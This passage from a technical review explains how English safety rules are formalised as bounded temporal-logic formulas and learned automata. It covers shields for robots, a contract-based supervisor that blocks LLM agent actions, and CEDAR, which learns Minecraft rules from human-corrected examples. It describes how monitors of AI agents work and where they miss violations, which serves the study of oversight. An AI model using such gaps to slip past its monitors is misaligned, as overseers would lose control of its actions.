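As with "the worker eventually gets a break", no finite run can break this rule, so the zero violations don't show whether it was followed. But Rodríguez and Sánchez mention "lack of recovery after instability" among the unshielded robots' violations, so they must have either applied a time limit when counting or treated the end of the run as one.

At 50 steps per second, a limit of one second gives

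G(speed > 10 → F[0, 50] speed ≤ 5)

Now a monitor can report a violation after one second, and a shield has a deadline for preventing it. If the robot could lose only one level of speed every two steps, slowing from 15 to 5 would take 20 steps, so the shield would have to start braking no later than 30 steps after the high speed began.

As with the one-second lull in the noise rule, a single slow step of 0.02 seconds satisfies the bounded formula. If "stabilization" means staying slow for two seconds, the formula becomes

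G(speed > 10 → F[0, 50] G[0, 100] speed ≤ 5)

| Behaviour over 20 seconds | No deadline | Within 1 second | Within 1 second, for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed 15 throughout | not broken | broken | broken |
| speed 15, with one step at speed 5 every 0.9 seconds | not broken | not broken | broken |
| speed 15 for half a second, then speed 4 | not broken | not broken | not broken |

Neither number was in the English sentence. An engineer would have to work them out from the harm the rule is meant to prevent, such as a fall or an overheated motor.

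Software agents have a natural deadline because their sessions end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats the rule "after the trigger, eventually the response" as undecided during a session and as broken if the session ends without the response. Its live check blocks only actions that make a violation permanent, so it never steps in for this kind of rule. Anand and colleagues' shield prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls. This works for a forgotten booking but helps less with an antidote, which can be given before the session ends and still be too late.

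### Learning a rule from corrected examples

CEDAR controls a player in Minecraft using instructions such as "keep collecting diamonds; sleep at night". It learns each rule directly as an automaton, without first translating it into a formula.

1. A search finds relevant symbols in a list of 1,429, which covers actions, objects and conditions such as "it is night". A language model cuts the selection down.
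2. The learning program makes up sequences of these symbols and asks the language model whether each one fits the instruction.
3. From the answers, it builds an automaton.
4. A person looks for a run that the automaton judges wrongly and supplies the right answer, which overrides the language model's. The program revises the automaton, and the loop repeats until the person finds no more mistakes.
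5. CEDAR combines the finished rule with an automaton for the task, so that the player can do only what both allow.

The learner determines the number of states by comparing how runs begin. Two beginnings belong to the same state if every continuation gets the same answer after both. For instance, "night" and "night, sleep" belong to different states because mining is forbidden after the first and allowed after the second.

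The language model's answers are sometimes wrong, so the learner has to tolerate some disagreement. If each answer is wrong with probability η, two beginnings that lead to the same state will get different answers with probability 2η(1 − η), or 18% of the time when η is 10%. The learner assigns two beginnings to different states only if their answers differ more often than that, plus a margin for chance.

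This suits rules with a few clearly different situations but is a problem for cumulative harm. Under a limit of 240 loud minutes, a run that begins with no loud minutes and one that begins with a single loud minute differ only if exactly 240 more follow. The learner would almost certainly merge them unless a person corrected it with a run of at least 241 loud minutes. In simulations by Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, most of the detected mistakes appeared in sequences of fewer than seven symbols. They recommend supplying counts as ready-made conditions, but then someone has to program "the limit has been reached" in advance.

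| Rule | Corrections from a person | States in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

(Another table in the paper appears to give three states for the mining rule.)

These are small numbers, but one of the researchers supplied all the corrections, so the experiment can't show whether other people would have given the same ones. They might well disagree about "sleep at night", which leaves unclear whether the player may finish digging out a diamond at dusk or has to go back to bed after waking early. An automaton for this rule could be drawn by hand with about four states: day, night before sleeping, night after sleeping, and broken. The learned one has nine, and someone would have to inspect them to find out whether the extra states reflect sensible details or mistakes.

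The finished rule worked well in the game. The comparison used Voyager and CodeAct, two agents that write their own code, each with and without an added check that the player sleeps at night. Each version had five trials.

| Agent | Found a diamond | Kept the sleep rule | Both in one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with the check | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeAct with the check | 0 | 3 | 0 |
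| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second row can't be right, because four and two successes in five trials must overlap in at least one trial. CEDAR would still be well ahead. The added check did little because it ran only after a piece of code had finished, so a long mining routine could continue into the night, whereas CEDAR checks the rule at every step.

It may also have had more help than the other agents. Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi say that this comparison involved no human corrections, but the sleep rule they used has nine states, like the one that took eight corrections. If the two are the same automaton, the other agents had no equivalent help except the check.

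Missing conditions are a risk here too. The language model can only choose from the list, so if nobody has programmed a condition for the player's health, CEDAR can't learn "stop when you are badly hurt". If the condition exists but the search misses it, the automaton may leave out part of the instruction, and the test runs may not reveal this. Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi warn that their learned rules are not certified for safety and shouldn't control physical robots without independent safeguards.

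### What a non-expert could check

| System | What a non-expert could check | What the experiments tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Peled | the two example traces, if the system showed them | whether the monitor matches an expert's formula, for 15 sentences | whether the formula is what a user meant, and how sensors supply the propositions |
| SafeTap | whether the robot did as told, and whether an explanation sounds reasonable | whether the shield enforces the experts' rules in simulation | whether the rules prevent falls, and whether the explanations are accurate |
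| CEDAR | whether a particular run in the game was acceptable | whether the player keeps the learned rule, in five trials | whether other people would teach the same rule, and how many mistakes they would miss |

CEDAR gives a non-expert the most influence, because judging a run requires no formal logic. But the person also has to find the runs that reveal a mistake, and people did this badly when they drew their own runs in the capture-the-flag experiments. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that, like PICK, finds them automatically. It picks traces that rule out about half of the candidate formulas whichever way the user answers. Choosing among 64 candidates takes about six judgements, whereas comparing them in pairs can take 63. The tool also breaks a long requirement into parts, so that each trace involves only a few propositions.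 For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced checking effort by a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier methods.
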